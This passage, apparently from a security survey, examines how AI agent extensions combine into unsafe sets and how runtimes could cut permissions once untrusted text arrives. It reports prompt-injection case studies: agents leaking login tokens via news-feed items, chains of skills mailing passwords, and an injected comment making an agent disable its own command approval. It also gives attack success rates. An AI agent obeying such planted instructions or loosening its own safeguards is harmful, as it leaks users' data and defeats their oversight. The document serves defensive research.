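- **Data outside the permitted scope**, such as private records mixed into a database that should contain only public ones.
- **False facts**, such as a note that lists an unsolved problem as resolved, which the agent then repeats to customers.

Across seven models, the harm occurred in 46.7% to 77.4% of runs, though not always through the saved file. Liao and colleagues found that it came about through the file in 61.0% of runs with false facts, 49.5% with instructions and 40.0% with data outside the permitted scope. False facts may work well because the agent only has to believe them, without accepting a suspicious request.

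Attacks through the saved file also succeeded more often when they began in the first skill's scripts (59.0%) than in its written instructions (44.4%). This fits how skills load, since an agent can run a script without the model reading its code. In 53.0% of all runs, the agent completed the user's task and also caused the harm, so a user who checked only whether the task was done would not have noticed the attack.

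However, a single attacker controlled both skills in every case, and nobody reviewed the agent's tool calls. The second skill's instructions also led the agent to use the planted content. The results therefore don't show how often a second skill that the attacker didn't control would pass on an attack. Shared files can still cause harm without any attacker. For example, the backup and debugging skills that Gandhi and colleagues described could publish the user's keys.

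Many agents also keep a memory, a set of notes that the runtime loads in later sessions. *AgentCanary* (2026) found that harmful content in memory was effective against most of the models it tested, apparently because they treated whatever they retrieved as reliable. Li and colleagues point out that a skill that writes to standing instruction files can change the agent's behavior in sessions that never use the skill. Uninstalling the skill wouldn't remove what it had written.

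An extension that changes settings files may not need the model to misunderstand anything. Li and colleagues describe skills that change the agent's configuration to allow dangerous operations in advance. The runtime reads and applies the configuration directly, regardless of how the model interprets the situation.

Claude Code had a related problem with settings that came with downloaded code. It read a project's settings at startup, before asking the user whether to trust the folder, so it ran any hook in those settings without the user's consent. Anthropic fixed this by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer before processing the settings. The fix protects someone who opens an unfamiliar project, but not someone whose skill rewrites the settings of a folder they already trust.

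## How common unsafe sets are, and when models act on them

Xie and colleagues paired the skills in SCR-Bench so that they would interact, so their results don't measure how often the extensions people publish form an unsafe set. Other researchers have scanned public marketplaces, and their estimates range from about one pair of skills in 25 to two pairs in more than a million, mostly because they count different things.

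### Skills that pass alone and fail in pairs

In *When Safe Skills Collide*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) built a scanner called SkillReact and ran it on 1,520 skills from the ClawHub marketplace. It looks for eight abilities: reading files, writing files, connecting to the network, accepting connections from it, reading environment variables, starting programs, accessing credentials and reading system information. A policy forbids ten combinations of these. For example, "data exfiltration" combines reading files with connecting to the network, and "dropper" combines connecting to the network, writing files and starting programs, which is enough to download and run a malicious program.

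SkillReact's policy is strict because it applies whether or not the agent reads untrusted content. The files and mail extensions would therefore fail it as a pair, although they pass the lethal trifecta test. Of the 1,520 skills, 869 (57.2%) each had a forbidden combination on their own.

The other 651 skills passed, and they form 211,575 pairs. For each pair, SkillReact merged the two skills' lists of abilities and checked the result against the policy. It flagged 47,075 pairs, or 22.25%. In 72% of these, one skill could read files and the other could connect to the network.

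This figure is too high, because SkillReact finds abilities by searching a skill's code and instructions for fixed text patterns. A phrase such as "call an API" counts as network access even if the skill never connects to anything. Wang and colleagues also had a language model label 50 of the skills, and its labels for file reading agreed with SkillReact's barely more often than chance.

The researchers therefore checked a sample by hand. One pair can match several forbidden combinations, and the flagged pairs produced 78,878 matches. The researchers drew 200 matches, 20 for each combination. Two language models from different companies assessed each match, and a human auditor then decided whether both skills really had the abilities and whether the harm was plausible. After weighting for how common each combination was, 18.2% of the matches met both criteria (95% confidence interval 11.3%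 to 27.4%).

If 18.2% of the 78,878 matches are valid, there are about 14,400 valid matches. Every risky pair has at least one valid match, so at most about 14,400 pairs, or 6.8% of all pairs, are risky. Flagged pairs make up 22.25% of all pairs. If 18.2% of them are risky, then 22.25% × 18.2% = 4.05% of all pairs are risky, or about 8,600. The true share could be lower still, since the valid matches may be concentrated in fewer pairs.

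If 4% of pairs are risky, someone who picked 15 of the 651 skills at random would have 105 pairs, and about four of them would be risky on average. Real users choose skills that suit their work, so their number could be higher or lower.

The audit was not fully independent, because one person made all the final decisions after seeing both models' answers. That person accepted the models' verdict in all 159 cases where the two models agreed. The overall rate also depends heavily on a few decisions. Data exfiltration accounts for 43% of all matches, but only 2 of its 20 sampled matches were confirmed. Changing one of those 20 decisions would move the overall rate by about two percentage points.

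### Whether the pair causes the harm

Wang and colleagues then tested whether models would act on such pairs. They put the text of two skills into the system prompt of Claude Code, turned off its permission prompts and recorded the calls the model wrote. They counted a harmful call even if the download would have failed.

The main test used 13 pairs, all of which included the same popular notes skill, and the prompt directly requested a dropper's actions. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote harmful calls in all 39 trials. It downloaded a script and ran it in 36 of them, and only downloaded it in the other three. The researchers later repeated the test on three pairs with stricter isolation, running each model nine times. Haiku downloaded and ran the script every time, Claude Opus 4.7 downloaded it eight times but never ran it, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 always refused.

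These trials don't show whether the pair of skills affected the outcome. To test that, Wang and colleagues kept the request the same and changed only the installed skills. They ran six models from other companies three times in each condition.

| Installed skills | Runs in which the model complied |
|---|---|
| None | 17 of 18 |
| Notes skill only | 12 of 18 |
| Partner skill only | 11 of 18 |
| Two unrelated skills | 12 of 18 |
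| The dropper pair | 11 of 18 |

The models complied most often with no skills installed, and the dropper pair had no more effect than two unrelated skills. In this test, the harm came from the request and the model's compliance with it. Wang and colleagues conclude that a combination of skills determines what the agent can reach, but whether the agent acts depends on the model.

Even the first half of that conclusion is doubtful for skills. The agent in the Claude Code trials had its own shell, so it could have downloaded and run a script with no skills at all. This fits Pandey and colleagues' premise that installing a skill gives the session no new privileges. If an agent already has a shell, a merged list of abilities shows what the skills are meant to do, not what they newly allow the agent to do. The list is more informative for MCP servers that bring their own credentials, because without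 the mail extension, the agent may have no way to send from the user's account.

The control doesn't rule out harm from combinations in general, though. A model can obey an explicit harmful request without a second skill, but when harm depends on one skill finding a target for another, as in SCR-Bench, removing either skill makes a difference. The six models in the control also answered only in text, without tools, and Haiku wasn't among them.

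The trials most like the calendar attack, where the request arrived as an injected instruction, produced no harm. In an earlier round that used short descriptions of abilities instead of real skills, the models wrote harmful calls in 17 of 81 trials, but in none of the 27 with injected instructions. With real skills, an instruction planted in a file failed in all 17 attempts.

### Tracing what passes between skills

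The scanner that Gandhi and colleagues built looks for evidence that something actually passes from one skill to another. It works in five steps:

1. It lists the files and environment variables that each skill reads and writes, and any skills it calls by name. It connects two skills if one reads what the other writes.
2. It adds connections that need no shared file, such as between a skill that returns a list of targets and a skill that acts on targets.
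3. A language model reads the skills and proposes further connections that run through their instructions or the conversation.
4. Fixed rules search for harmful paths, such as one from private data to a skill that sends data out.
5. A model checks each path against the skills' files. It must quote evidence that one skill produces the item, that the next uses it, that the agent could carry it across in normal use, and that the result goes beyond what the user authorized.

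Gandhi and colleagues tested the scanner on 1,325 labeled sets of skills, mostly adapted from SCR-Bench. It found 665 of the 668 risky sets and raised 9 false alarms on the 657 harmless ones. A language model that just read each set found 657 of the risky sets but raised 362 false alarms.

These scores may partly reflect overlap between the scanner's rules and the benchmark. Of the scanner's seven rules, one checks for an action on a target that another skill found, and another checks for an assessment that takes the place of approval. SCR-Bench was designed around much the same risks.

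The scanner found far less among public skills. Gandhi and colleagues ran it on 1,587 skills from the 75 most-starred GitHub repositories that contain skills, and confirmed two cross-skill vulnerabilities. The scanner had reported no problem in any of the four skills involved when it checked each one alone.

The first vulnerability involves a skill that retrieves old Claude Code conversations and a skill by another author that posts to Slack. The two skills share no files. In the test, an old conversation contained a web page where an attacker had hidden an instruction. When the agent retrieved the conversation, GPT-5.2-Codex followed the instruction in 2 of 12 runs and GLM-5 in 7 of 12.

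In the second, one skill monitors news feeds and the other runs a diagnostic check with a stored login token. An attacker publishes a feed item that presents a web address as the place to send the diagnostic request. If the agent passes this address to the diagnostic skill, that skill sends the token there. This happened in 5 of 12 runs with GPT-5.2-Codex and 6 of 12 with GLM-5. The attack closely resembles the accident with Hardy's compiler, since the attacker supplies a destination and the diagnostic skill supplies the permission.

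### Shared abilities and traced paths

The 1,587 skills form about 1.26 million pairs, so Gandhi and colleagues confirmed roughly one pair in 630,000 as unsafe. Wang and colleagues estimated the rate at one in 25.

SkillReact counts a pair if the two skills together have the abilities needed to cause harm. Human auditors removed cases where an ability wasn't real or the harm was implausible, but the study didn't require anyone to show how data would get from one skill to the other. Gandhi and colleagues required a complete path with evidence for every step, and built a working attack for each of the two paths they found. The skills they studied also came from popular repositories, whose authors may be more careful than the average author on ClawHub.

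Two is probably an undercount of the cross-skill vulnerabilities in public skills. Gandhi and colleagues couldn't measure how many their scanner missed, but their first finding suggests that there are more. Only the agent's context connected the history skill to the Slack skill, and it could likewise connect any skill that retrieves strangers' text to any skill that sends messages. The scanner's instructions, however, required evidence of a connection beyond an agent's ability to use both skills. This reduces false alarms but excludes many of the cases covered by the four-premise argument, in which a shared context is enough to connect two skills.

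A marketplace that wants a list of problems to fix would get more from traced paths. Counting abilities would better show a user whether a stranger's text could reach both private data and a way to send it out, although the count includes many pairs that no real attack would use.

### A census of MCP tools

In *Parasites in the Toolchain*, Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025) collected 1,360 MCP servers with 12,230 tools and looked for three abilities that closely match the lethal trifecta: bringing in outside text, reading private data and sending data out.

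A language model read the tools' descriptions, and after manual checks 5,666 tools appeared to have at least one of these abilities. The researchers then ran these tools in the code editor Cursor and confirmed the abilities in 1,062 of them (8.7% of all tools), on 370 servers (27.2%). This may be an undercount, because some servers needed accounts or other software that the researchers couldn't easily set up.

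Nearly all the confirmed tools had only one of the abilities. Among the servers, 128 could bring in outside text, 155 could read private data and 96 could send data out, but only two could do all three. A policy against combining all three would therefore pass almost every server if it checked each one separately.

Larger sets are much more likely to have all three abilities. If a user picked servers at random, these counts imply that about 1% of three-server sets would have all three, compared with about 40% of 15-server sets. Someone who uses an agent for office work may get all three with fewer servers, since web search, documents and mail are obvious things to connect.

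Zhao and colleagues also tried ten combinations of tools in Cursor, which was set to run all tool calls without confirmation. In each combination, one tool retrieved text containing an attacker's instruction, a second could read private data and a third could send it out. Nine of the ten combinations leaked data at least once in ten runs, but the attack succeeded in only 36 of the 100 runs. The combination that never leaked data paired a web scraper with a work planner and a tool for naming music collections. The researchers suggest that a model is harder to lead through tools with so little in common.

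Whether data leaked depended heavily on the model. With one typical combination (a web page, a file and an email), GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 leaked nothing in 75 runs each, while Gemini 2.5 Flash leaked data in 53 of 75. The program around the model sometimes mattered too. GPT-4.1 leaked data in 9 of 15 runs in Codex but in only 3 of 60 across four other programs.

### Chains of several skills

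In *CompoSkill*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether an injected instruction could get an agent to use a chain of skills without the instruction naming them. They built 380 work tasks for 76 job roles, using popular ClawHub skills that had each passed the platform's safety audit.

In one example, an agent checking a software release searches the web and finds a request to compile the latest configuration into an audit report and send it to outside auditors. The configuration contains database passwords. The agent reads it with one skill, formats it with a second and mails it with a third.

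A chain "formed" if the agent used all three kinds of skill in order and passed the same sensitive material along. The attack succeeded if the last step also had its harmful effect. The table shows the results in two agent programs, Nanobot and OpenClaw.

| Model | Nanobot: chain formed / attack succeeded | OpenClaw: chain formed / attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 25.8% / 15.2% | 13.4% / 12.1% |
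| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 54.3% / 25.4% | 39.9% / 36.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 64.1% / 45.6% | 48.2% / 45.8% |
| LongCat-2.0 | 44.3% / 28.4% | 35.0% / 34.5% |

In Nanobot, agents often assembled a chain without completing the harm. In OpenClaw, a chain that formed usually succeeded.

Liu and colleagues also varied the length of the chain, using DeepSeek-V4 in Nanobot. The average success rate was 35.2% with two skills, 55.4% with three, 37.8% with four, 33.6% with five and 21.8% with six. They suggest that a middle step, such as formatting a report, makes the handover look routine, while further steps mostly add chances of failure. A check on merged abilities can flag the first and last skills no matter how many come between them, but a scanner that traces data has to follow every step.

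This experiment lacks the control that changed the interpretation of SkillReact's trials. Liu and colleagues didn't run the same injected requests without the skills, so some attacks might have worked through the agent's built-in tools. They argue that prompt injection merely delivers the attack and that the combination of skills causes the harm, but their results don't separate the effect of the injection from the effect of the combination.

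When Liu and colleagues removed every skill flagged by a scanner that checks one skill at a time, the share of chains that formed fell from 63.2% to between 31.6% and 40.8%, depending on the scanner. Reviewing a new skill together with the installed set can catch much more than reviewing it alone. In *ColluSkill* (Zeng, Qin and colleagues, 2026), a reviewer called ChainGuard that works this way cut the success rate of attacks split across three skills from 69.0% to 22.5%, while harmless workflows passed about as often as before.

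### Training a model to rank instructions

An unsafe set would matter much less if the model itself could keep the extensions apart. Training a model to give some roles in the prompt more weight than others is a step toward this. The usual order, from most to least weight, is system, developer, user and tools.

Some training examples contain conflicts between ranks, such as a web page that contains an instruction when the user only wanted the page summarized. The developer trains the model to ignore the lower-ranked instruction. Other examples contain lower-ranked text that the model should use, such as a note in a search result that more results are on the next page. Without this second kind of example, the model could learn to ignore tools altogether.

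Such a ranking separates the user from the tools, but not one extension from another. Text from the calendar and files extensions has the same rank, so the ranking doesn't determine which of them may influence a call to the mail extension. A skill's instructions may even rank as high as the system prompt. Ranking instructions also does little about false facts, such as a wrong address for a colleague in an invitation.

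It's also unclear how well such training holds up against attackers who adapt to it. The claims in *RAISED* (2026), which presents a training method against prompt injection, cover only attacks written without reference to the trained model. The researchers also tried a program that improves its attacks by trial and error, but it got no useful feedback, so they didn't count its failure as evidence that the model was robust.

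*AdvSim2Real* (2026) trained web agents directly against attackers that adapt. Before this training, attacks spoiled 40% to 46% of the tasks that the agents completed when not attacked, depending on the attacker. After training, attacks spoiled 31% to 39%.

### Injection results from 2026

Developers now publish prompt injection results in system cards, the documents that describe a model's safety tests. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of attacks typed directly into the chat, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). It failed more often when attacks arrived through tools and outside content, as a stranger's invitation would.

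According to The Decoder, Anthropic reported that no attack on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. In a broader test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for the earlier Opus 4.8. These are very good results, but zero successes in 129 scenarios is compatible with a true success rate of about 2%, even if the scenarios are a fair sample of what attackers would try.

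Results for the same model can vary greatly with the setting. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, resisted all 200 attack attempts in a restricted coding environment. VentureBeat, citing the model's system card, reported that a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without the safeguards and 57.1% with them.

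Independent tests from October 2026 found higher compromise rates than the best system-card figures. *INFUSE* (2026) tested a range of models without added defenses. On average, injections compromised 19.6% of runs when graded by a language model, or 15.4% when measured by an automatic check.

The attacker's goal also strongly affects how often injections succeed. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) compared injections that had a fixed target, regardless of what the user wanted, with "near-target" injections, which aimed for a wrong result close to the user's own task. The table shows success rates on AgentDojo with one attempt and with three.

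| Model | Fixed target, one → three attempts | Near-target, one → three attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.7% → 1.5% | 3.4% → 7.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.0% → 1.5% | 5.4% → 10.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 1.5% → 1.5% | 6.2% → 16.4% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.7% → 4.4% | 13.1% → 27.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8% → 2.3% | 13.7% → 32.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 2.2% → 5.9% | 16.4% → 32.2% |

With near-target injections, GPT-5.6 Sol failed about four times as often as Claude Opus 5, although the two look equally safe in the first column. Injections succeeded less often when the nearby result was harmful rather than just wrong, at rates of 1.4% to 5.7% with one attempt.

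Near-target attacks are especially relevant to extensions. In the shadowing attack, the user wanted to send mail, and the malicious tool description changed only the recipient. A model that has learned to spot requests unrelated to the task might well miss such a change.

### Attackers who adapt

A test with fixed injections measures resistance to attacks that somebody has already written. A real attacker can revise the text until it works.

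*BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested injections against seven models on 1,024 browser tasks. The original injections succeeded on 0.49% to 4.00% of tasks. The researchers then made up to 64 attempts per task, revising the injection in response to the agent and stopping once an attack succeeded. The success rate rose to 30.66% for Claude Sonnet 5, 65.23% for GPT-5.5 and between 78.81% and 95.41% for the other five.

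The fixed injections also gave the wrong ranking of the models. They succeeded more often against Sonnet 5 (2.05%) than against GPT-5.5 (0.49%), but Sonnet 5 was much harder to attack with revised injections.

Attacks that only changed the agent's answer were much easier than attacks that changed something in an application. For Sonnet 5, the adapted rates were 40.57% for changing the answer and 7.90% for changing an application. For GPT-5.5, they were 81.43% and 28.52%. The lower rate is more relevant if the stranger wants the agent to send a message, and the higher rate if they only want to distort the briefing.

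Better models may not solve prompt injection, since they can also write better attacks. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) concludes that frontier models might remain vulnerable to increasingly sophisticated injections as they improve.

### Why a low rate isn't a permission boundary

If the agent has no permission to send mail, a call to send mail fails whatever an attacker writes and however often they try. A model's resistance to attacks doesn't provide the same assurance, because its attack success rate is an average over the attacks in a test, and attackers can use others.

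Attackers can also send the same text to many people. If an invitation had a 0.05% chance of working and reached 100,000 agents, it would succeed about 50 times on average.

An average can also hide large differences between tasks. More than a fifth of attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 in the graphical interface still hadn't worked after 200 attempts. If every attempt had carried an independent 17.8% chance of success, about 95% of attacks would have worked within 15 attempts, so some tasks must have been much easier to attack than others. Users have no good way of knowing how easy their own task is to attack.

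Even so, a lower rate has some value because an attacker needs more attempts. The attacker in *BrowseSafe++* learned after each attempt whether it had worked and could try again up to 63 times. A stranger who sends calendar invitations may hear nothing back, and the user may become suspicious well before the tenth one. The gap between Sonnet 5 and the weakest models is large enough to matter when choosing a model.

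Many failures involve no attacker. An agent may attach the wrong document to a briefing, for example, without anyone having searched for wording that would make it do so. For failures like this, the average failure rate on realistic tasks is a fair measure of the risk, and halving it roughly halves the number of mistakes. Withholding permissions can't prevent these mistakes if the task needs those permissions.

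## Reducing permissions as sources mix

By default, an agent keeps the union of its extensions' permissions no matter what it reads. A runtime could instead remove permissions as text from less trusted sources enters the context. Such rules set permissions for the whole session, without trying to determine which sentence prompted which call. Most of these rules come from older systems in which programs by different authors ran side by side.

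### Java stack inspection

In the 1990s, web browsers began to run applets, small Java programs downloaded from web pages, alongside the browser's trusted code. An applet had no permission to delete the user's files, but it could call library functions that had that permission. Java's designers handled this with the call stack, the list of functions that have started but not yet finished. Each entry, called a frame, shows whose code is running.

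Wallach and Felten (1998), in *Understanding Java Stack Inspection*, describe what happens before a dangerous operation, such as opening a file. The runtime goes through the frames from newest to oldest and applies these rules to each:

- If local policy forbids the frame's code to use the resource, or the frame has disabled the privilege, the runtime refuses the operation.
- If the frame has explicitly enabled the privilege for that resource, the runtime allows the operation and stops searching.
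- Otherwise, the runtime moves on to the next older frame.

If the search reached the end of the stack, Netscape's version refused the operation, while Sun's and Microsoft's allowed it.

In general, an operation needs the permission of every caller on the stack, unless a trusted function takes responsibility by enabling the privilege. Suppose an applet calls a trusted clean-up function and passes it the name of the password file. The applet's frame is still on the stack when the function tries to delete the file, so the runtime refuses. The same rule would have protected Tymshare's billing records, because the user who ran the compiler would have been on the stack, and the compiler would have enabled its own privilege only for the statistics file.

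### History-based access control

Stack inspection protects a function from its callers but not from the functions it calls, as Abadi and Fournet (2003) pointed out in *Access Control based on Execution History*. Suppose A calls B, B returns, and A then calls C. B is no longer on the stack when C runs, even though B's result may have determined what A has C do.

In one example, a trusted program calls an untrusted plug-in to get the name of a temporary file, then deletes that file. The plug-in returns the name of the password file. When the program calls the delete function, only trusted code is on the stack, so the runtime allows the password file to be deleted.

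Abadi and Fournet's remedy takes account of all the code that has run. Each piece of code has static rights S, which depend mostly on where it came from. The runtime also keeps a set of current rights R, and updates it whenever a piece of code runs:

R ← R ∩ S(code)

The plug-in has no right to delete files, so R loses that right when the plug-in runs and doesn't regain it when the plug-in returns. The deletion then fails, even though the program's author never thought about plug-ins.

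Trusted code can restore lost rights, up to its own static rights, in two ways. With "Grant", less trusted code calls a trusted function, which checks the situation, adds rights for one block of code and gives them up afterwards. With "Accept", a program calls less trusted code, checks the result and then restores the rights it had before the call. Both are risky, but they let an auditor see exactly which code to check.

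Given the same static rights, code never has more rights under the history-based approach than under the stack-based one. Old programs may therefore stop working under the history-based approach, but they should be at least as secure. Pistoia, Banerjee and Naumann also describe this approach as safe but liable to block authorized code.

### Why an agent resembles the plug-in case

With the calendar and mail extensions, the sequence is as follows:

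1. The model writes a call to the calendar extension, which returns the invitation.
2. That call is now over, so the calendar extension would no longer be on a stack.
3. The invitation stays in the prompt, and the model reads it again before each later output.
4. The model writes a call to the mail extension. The stack would now contain only the runtime and the mail extension, both of which may send mail.

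Stack inspection would allow the message, but the history-based rule would block it because the history would still include the calendar extension, which has no permission to send mail.

The agent's case is harder than the plug-in's, though. A file name affects only the parts of a program that use it, and a programmer can check that the file is in the temporary folder before restoring any rights. An invitation can influence any later call the model writes, and no comparable check exists for ordinary language.

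Text can also influence an agent without any code running. Invariant Labs' shadowing attack, for instance, works even if the agent never calls the malicious tool. A history of executed code would omit that tool, so the runtime has to track all the text it loads. It also has to consider who wrote the text, because a trustworthy calendar extension can pass on text written by a stranger.

### What strict intersection leaves

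Suppose the runtime uses each extension's manifest as its static rights. The agent starts with all three permissions and calls the calendar extension:

{events, documents, mail} ∩ {events} = {events}

The agent can now read more events, but it can't open the meeting notes or send the briefing. If the runtime also counts the tool descriptions it loads at startup, then {events} ∩ {documents} ∩ {mail} = ∅, and the agent has no permissions before the user types anything.

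*AgentKernel* (2026), a proposed operating system for agents, has a similar rule. It intersects the permissions of all the skills in an agent with the agent's own maximum, so adding a skill can never widen what the agent may do. Taken literally, this means that an agent with one skill for reading calendars and another for sending mail can do neither.

Intersection made more sense in Java, where trusted local code could do nearly everything and an applet could do very little, so the intersection of the two was the applet's rights. Extensions, by contrast, usually complement each other, because people install a second one to do something the first can't.

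It would be better to intersect the sets of actions that each source's text may influence. If strangers' text may influence what the agent reads but not what it sends, the invitation removes only the permission to send mail. But manifests don't contain this information, so someone has to supply it separately.

### Permission re-delegation on Android

Phone apps can also misuse each other's permissions. *Permission Re-Delegation* (Felt, Wang and colleagues, 2011) studies Android apps that use a permission on behalf of an app that lacks it, a special case of the confused deputy problem. On Android 2.2, any app could get the Settings app to turn Wi-Fi, Bluetooth or location tracking on or off, although an app normally needs the user's approval to change these settings.

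Of 872 apps, 320 (37%) had sensitive permissions and accepted requests from other apps through routes their manifests didn't protect. This made them possible targets, though not necessarily vulnerable. The researchers then examined the phone's 16 built-in apps more closely and built attacks using 15 vulnerabilities in five of them.

Their defense, IPC Inspection, is named after inter-process communication, the messages that programs send each other. When a receiving app D gets a request from an app R, the operating system updates D's permissions:

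P(D) ← P(D) ∩ P(R)

R's permissions stay the same. Android normally starts a separate copy of the receiving app to handle a request from a less privileged app, and only the copy loses permissions. This avoids disrupting an app the user is working in. IPC Inspection blocked all the attacks the researchers had found.

Felt and colleagues left out two parts of Abadi and Fournet's scheme. They don't let apps restore their own permissions, because developers might do so every time a call failed. They also don't reduce an app's permissions when it receives a reply to its own request. Their example is Beer Cloud, an app that finds bars serving a particular beer. It gets a barcode from a scanner app, then sends the beer and the user's location to its own server. The scanner has no location permission, so Beer Cloud would stop working if the scanner's reply reduced Beer Cloud's permissions.

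The IPC Inspection paper acknowledges that a malicious reply could cause an attack but considers this uncommon. For agents, attacks usually arrive this way. The invitation reaches the model as a reply to its own call, so IPC Inspection would not remove the agent's permission to send mail. Beer Cloud can safely accept a reply because its code does only one thing with a barcode, whereas a model may treat a reply as a new instruction.

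### The low-water-mark rule

Another approach gives each source a level of trust. *ClawMMU* (2026), a system that protects agents' stored memory, uses the low-water-mark rule, which Biba published in 1977. Under this rule, anything that reads untrusted data becomes untrusted itself. If a session has trust level L and reads data with level d, the update is

L ← min(L, d)

Each action that could do harm also has a minimum level, and the runtime refuses the action if L is below it. Suppose the user has level 2, strangers have level 0, and sending mail requires level 2. After the agent reads the invitation, it can still open the meeting notes and draft the briefing, but it can't send mail.

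Under the low-water-mark rule, a second invitation from another stranger wouldn't reduce the level any further, whereas each new extension can remove another permission when the runtime intersects manifests. However, the low-water-mark rule works best if all sources fit on one scale. Felt and colleagues found that Android apps don't, because two apps' permissions often overlap without either set containing the other. It is similarly unclear whether a calendar extension's text should outrank a mail extension's.

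In *ClawMMU*, memory the agent derives from several inputs gets the lowest authority among them, and only the owner can raise it. An agent that compacts its conversation needs the same rule. If the conversation includes a stranger's message, the summary should keep the stranger's low authority even if none of the wording is left, because it may still contain the stranger's idea. *ClawMMU* also has to handle checkpoints, the saved states an agent can return to, because an old checkpoint could otherwise bring back authority the owner has revoked.

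### The Chinese wall

In *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (1989), Brewer and Nash formalized a rule for consultants who advise competing companies. As Sandhu summarizes it in *The Chinese Wall Lattice*, the rule groups competing companies into conflict-of-interest classes and lets a consultant see the files of only one company per class. Suppose banks A and B are in one class and oil companies X and Y are in another. A new consultant can start with any of the four, but after reading bank A's files can no longer read bank B's. The consultant can still choose one of the oil companies.

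An agent's runtime could put outside text and private documents in the same class. After reading the stranger's invitation, the agent couldn't open the confidential document. But it could still send mail, so the stranger could get it to send an insulting message in the user's name.

Abadi and Fournet showed that history-based rights can enforce a simple Chinese wall. In their example, a program can first run code from either of two companies, but running one company's code removes the right to run the other's.

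The table shows what the agent may do after it has read the invitation under each rule.

| Rule | Open the private document | Send mail |
|---|---|---|
| Union of permissions | yes | yes |
| Stack inspection | yes | yes |
| IPC Inspection | yes | yes |
| Intersection of manifests | no | no |
| Low-water-mark, with mail reserved for trusted sessions | yes | no |
| Chinese wall between outside text and private documents | no | yes |

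The first three rules allow both the briefing and the leak, while the other three block both. No session-wide rule can allow the briefing and block the leak unless it can restore permissions, because the user's task and the stranger's attack need the same two permissions after the same text has arrived.

### Endorsement and fresh sessions

Endorsement, such as Abadi and Fournet's "Accept", restores a permission after someone has decided to trust the data for a stated use. Endorsement works well when a program can check the result, for example by confirming that an event's start time is valid. A program can't check in the same way whether a briefing is appropriate, but the user can read the recipient and the text before approving the message. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) proposes a defense against attacks that spread between agents. The defense doesn't let the model endorse its own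 output, which makes sense because the untrusted text may have influenced the model's judgment.

A fresh session restores permissions because it starts without the untrusted text. Sandhu criticized Brewer and Nash's model as too restrictive for practical use because it doesn't distinguish users from the programs acting for them. That distinction also matters for agents, because although a consultant can't forget bank A's files, a new session's empty context doesn't contain the invitation, even if the user has read it.

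*Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (Dongol, 2026) proves when such measures work and checks the results with the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. The proofs compare an agent that an attacker can mislead with a reference agent that follows the same plan but never obeys instructions in untrusted text. The plan is fixed before either agent reads such text.

An agent has "relative integrity" if any sequence of trusted inputs and actions that an attacker can cause could also occur with the reference agent. A second property requires that the reference agent could leak the same information, and a third requires that the same runs of the reference agent match both the leak and the actions. The table shows the results for agents whose tools are revoked at different points.

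| When the runtime revokes or restores tools | All three properties |
|---|---|
| Revokes them at or before the first untrusted read | hold |
| Revokes them after the agent has read an email and then a secret | fail |
| Revokes them between the email and the secret | fail |
| Revokes them, then restores them only in a fresh session | hold |
| Restores them while the untrusted text is still in the context | fail |

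Revoking the tools between the two reads fails because an injection can take effect before the revocation and make the agent send what it already has in memory. In the last row, the new session may still contain the stranger's instruction if the runtime copies in a summary of the old conversation. The agent could also read the instruction again from a saved file or its memory.

The reduction also fails if the agent can undo it. In a 2025 vulnerability in GitHub Copilot, a comment in a source file instructed the agent to change a settings file so that commands no longer needed approval, and then to run a command. Dongol shows that revoking the command's approval after the agent reads the comment doesn't help, because the agent can still restore that approval by editing the settings. The runtime must also prevent the agent from changing those settings.

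Even when permissions are reduced at the right time, the reduction can block the user's own task. In one AgentDojo test, the user asks the agent to pay a bill that also contains an injected instruction to pay the attacker. Revoking the payment tool when the agent reads the bill stops both payments. Dongol's narrower alternative is a list of approved payees, which lets the agent pay the bill but doesn't stop an injected second payment to someone on the list.

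Dongol's test also accepts some harmful outcomes. If an attacker can put their own name in an invoice's payee field, the reference agent will pay them too, so an injection that causes the same payment doesn't count as a failure. The proofs therefore show that obeying injected instructions gives an attacker nothing extra, which is weaker than showing that the agent is safe.

### Meta's Rule of Two

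Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this approach into a guideline that developers can apply without assigning levels or rights to every source. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in a session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

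If a task needs all three in a single session, the agent shouldn't act autonomously. A person must approve its actions, or the developer must have another reliable way to validate them. The rule builds on the lethal trifecta.

Meta's main example is Email-Bot, an agent that manages a user's inbox. A spam message contains an instruction to collect private mail and forward it to the attacker. The developer can prevent this by removing any one of the properties:

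- Without A, Email-Bot processes only messages from trustworthy senders, so the spam never enters its context.
- Without B, it has no sensitive data to forward, for instance because it runs in a test environment.
- Without C, it can send messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft.

The same choices apply to the calendar, files and mail extensions. The runtime could hide invitations from strangers, withhold private documents, or ask the user to approve each message.

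An agent can sometimes switch from one pair of properties to another within a session. Meta describes an agent that starts with A and C so that it can use the internet, then makes a one-way switch, losing the ability to communicate when it gains access to internal systems. The untrusted text is still in the context, but the agent can no longer send out what it finds. This is much like a Chinese wall, except that the agent can have two of the three properties instead of one.

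One criticism is that having only two properties doesn't make an agent safe. Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes a diagram of the rule that labels every overlap of two properties "Safe". But an agent with A and C might follow a stranger's instruction to send insulting messages, even if it can't read private data.

A defender of the rule could argue that the user's mail account is a sensitive system, so an agent that can send from it also has B. This would answer the example, but the pair A and C would then be safe only where the agent can't affect anything important, as in Meta's test environment. The calendar and mail extensions would also have all three properties without the files extension. Meta's own claim is weaker than the diagram suggests. It describes the rule as a way to avoid the most severe consequences of prompt injection and warns that agents can follow it and still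 fail.

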